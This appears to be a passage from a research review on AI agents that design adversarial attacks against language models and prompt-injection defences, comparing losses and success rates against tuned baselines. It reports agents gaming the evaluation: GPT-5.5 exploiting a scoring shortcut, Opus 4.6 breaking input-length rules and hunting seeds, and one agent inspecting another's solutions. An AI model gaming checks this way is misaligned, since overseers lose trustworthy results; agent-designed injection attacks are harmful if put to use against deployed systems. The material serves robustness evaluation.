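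The scores below are losses per token, so lower is better. A loss of 0.3 means the model typically gives each required token a probability of about 74%, and a loss of 2.2 means about 11%. I-GCG is an improved version of GCG, and ADC is a 2024 attack that searches among blends of tokens.

| Attack | Qwen 2.5 | Llama 2 | Gemma | Gemma 2 | Llama 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADC, default settings | 8.6 | 6.6 | 4.3 | 0.3 | 2.6 | 4.5 |
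| ADC, tuned | 5.2 | 10.9 | 7.0 | 1.3 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| GCG, tuned | 5.3 | 3.1 | 3.6 | 1.7 | 2.7 | 3.3 |
| I-GCG, tuned | 2.2 | 3.2 | 3.3 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| Agent's version 82 | 0.3 | 4.5 | 2.3 | 1.4 | 0.8 | 1.9 |

The agent's algorithm has the best average, but it isn't the best on every model. On Llama-2-7B it lost to several tuned attacks, although the agent had run 44 of its experiments on that model. On Gemma-2-2B, ADC with its default settings beat all the agent's algorithms in the comparison. Testing only Qwen-2.5-7B would have greatly exaggerated the agent's lead.

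Ordinary tuning overfitted to the model it was done on. Optuna tuned every attack on Qwen-2.5-7B, which improved ADC on that model but made it worse on the other four. Of the 12 tuned attacks that Panfilov and colleagues tested on all five models, nine did better on average than with default settings and three did worse. The agent's algorithms transferred better, but this may be partly because the agent developed them on three models, while Optuna used only one.

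Tuning an older attack could still make up for years of apparent progress. After tuning, the 2023 attack GCG had an average loss of 3.26, the same as the 2026 attack TAO with default settings. Panfilov and colleagues had removed the parts of TAO that are specific to jailbreaks, so the result applies only to its search method.

### From random tokens to a defended model

Panfilov and colleagues then tried the algorithms on Meta-SecAlign-70B, a language model trained to ignore instructions in outside text. A model from the same family is among the defences that Nasr and colleagues broke. The goal was to make Meta-SecAlign-70B print one fixed word instead of following the user's instruction. The best agent-designed method succeeded on all 50 test instructions, and the best tuned baseline on 41 (82%). The agent had not used this model or this task in development.

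The lead is unlikely to be chance. One attack succeeded every time, so all nine disagreements are in its favour, and McNemar's formula gives 9²/9 = 9, well above the threshold of 3.84. But the size of the lead depends on the baseline. The paper's first version gave 56% for the best baseline, which made the lead look more than twice as large. Printing a set word is also an easy goal. It is useful for comparing attacks but is a poor measure of how often an attacker could hijack a real system.

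Most of the gains came from combining parts of published attacks and tuning the result. In the random-token task, at least 87 of the agent's 124 versions changed only settings. The agent also added ways to escape when a search got stuck, which Panfilov and colleagues consider the main source of new ideas. They found no fundamentally new kind of algorithm. This matters less for testing defences, because human experts have also broken most defences with known techniques.

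### Which agent, and when

In a later version of the study, Panfilov and colleagues gave the random-token task to four agents. These are the losses on Qwen-2.5-7B for each agent's best version:

| Designer | Targets used in development | Unseen targets |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.12 | 0.26 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| GPT-5.5, without a shortcut | 1.06 | 2.10 |
| Best existing attack, tuned by Optuna | 1.70 | 2.45 |
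| GLM 5.1 | 1.89 | 3.64 |
| GPT-5.5, with a shortcut | 0.09 | 0.04 |

GLM 5.1 did worse than automatic tuning, while Opus 4.6 and Kimi K2.6 did far better. If one team tested its defence with GLM 5.1 and another used Kimi K2.6, their results would not be comparable, even if both teams reported that an AI agent had designed the attack.

A score therefore needs the agent's name and version as well as its budget. *Robust Context-Aware Detection of Malicious Instructions in Text* (2026) gives this information for its adaptive test, in which Gemini 3.1 Pro rewrites each injected instruction over six rounds. But a defence tested with a newer agent next year will probably face a stronger attack and look weaker than one tested today. A leaderboard could correct for this by running each new agent against all the old defences too. It would also have to keep the successful attacks, because a company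 may withdraw the model that wrote them.

### Published breaks in the training data

Several defences in AutoAdvExBench have published breaks, and an agent's training data may include them. This makes comparisons between defences unfair. An agent may be able to reuse a published break of k-WTA but has to invent one for a new defence, so the new defence is likely to face a weaker attack. An adversarial example is still valid wherever the idea for the attack came from.

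Carlini and colleagues did not think this was a serious problem in 2025. Their agents broke few defences, and adding the paper that described a break to the agent's instructions barely helped. Both results show that those agents were too weak to use the information. The results are therefore little reason to think the problem would be minor for an agent that can reliably carry out a published attack.

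Testing agents on new defences avoids the problem when measuring agents. The problem is harder to solve when ranking defences, because older defences have more published attacks than new ones. Giving the agent every known attack at the start, as in Claudini, at least makes general techniques equally available against each defence.

### Agents that exploit the scoring

The version in the last row of the agent table has the lowest loss, but it isn't a useful attack. Within eight attempts, GPT-5.5 had found a way to use the required output as part of the starting input, which made the random-token task easy without improving the search. Testing on unseen targets didn't reveal the problem because the shortcut worked on them too. On Meta-SecAlign-70B, this version did worse than the best tuned baseline. Panfilov and colleagues told the agent not to use the shortcut and left this version out of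 the main comparison.

In another run, Opus 4.6 ran out of real improvements and began making its inputs longer than the rules allowed, searching for lucky random seeds and starting each attack from the previous best answer. These changes sharply reduced the loss on the development data but did not help on held-out items. In yet another run, GPT-5.5's agent found that a Claude agent was using the same processors, inspected that agent's solutions and tried to build on them. The team stopped that run and restarted it from an earlier point.

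*Heads of Security* (2026) describes a stricter set-up. The developers of a prompt-injection defence had GPT-5.6-Sol attack it with the Claudini procedure. The agent could read the model's weights, gradients and all earlier results. It could not change the development tasks, random seed, input length, compute limit or test for success, and it never saw the 100 evaluation pairs, which the developers used only once, after choosing the final attack. These rules close most of the loopholes above. But the developers chose the agent and its instructions for a test of their own defence, so for a ranking it would be better if an outside team made those choices.

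### When the agent finds nothing

Panfilov and colleagues propose that any new defence should at least have to withstand attacks designed by agents. As with any attack, withstanding these doesn't prove that a defence is robust.

Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AutoDojo*, come closest to comparing defences with a standard attacker. They tested ten prompt-injection defences with a language model that revised the attacks within a small, fixed budget and saw only how often each version succeeded. They argue that attacks designed with human help, such as those of Nasr and colleagues, are neither reproducible nor scalable. On agents that ran on GPT-4o-mini, the filter PIGuard had blocked all of the benchmark's fixed attacks, but the revised attacks succeeded 28.0% of the time. Nasr and colleagues had reached a 71% success rate against PIGuard with far more computation. The studies used different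 set-ups, so the gap doesn't precisely measure what *AutoDojo*'s attacker missed, but 28.0% is clearly not a safe estimate of the filter's weakness.

In the same test, the defence Progent kept attack success near the low level seen under the fixed attacks. This may reflect real protection, since Progent restricts which tools an agent may use, or the attacker may have lacked the budget or ideas to get around it. *APEX* (2026) reports a case where the attacker was apparently too weak. When AutoDojo was run with DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the model under attack, the revised attacks did little better than the original ones. *APEX* excludes this result from the evidence for its own defence because an attack that adds so little pressure is a poor test of robustness.
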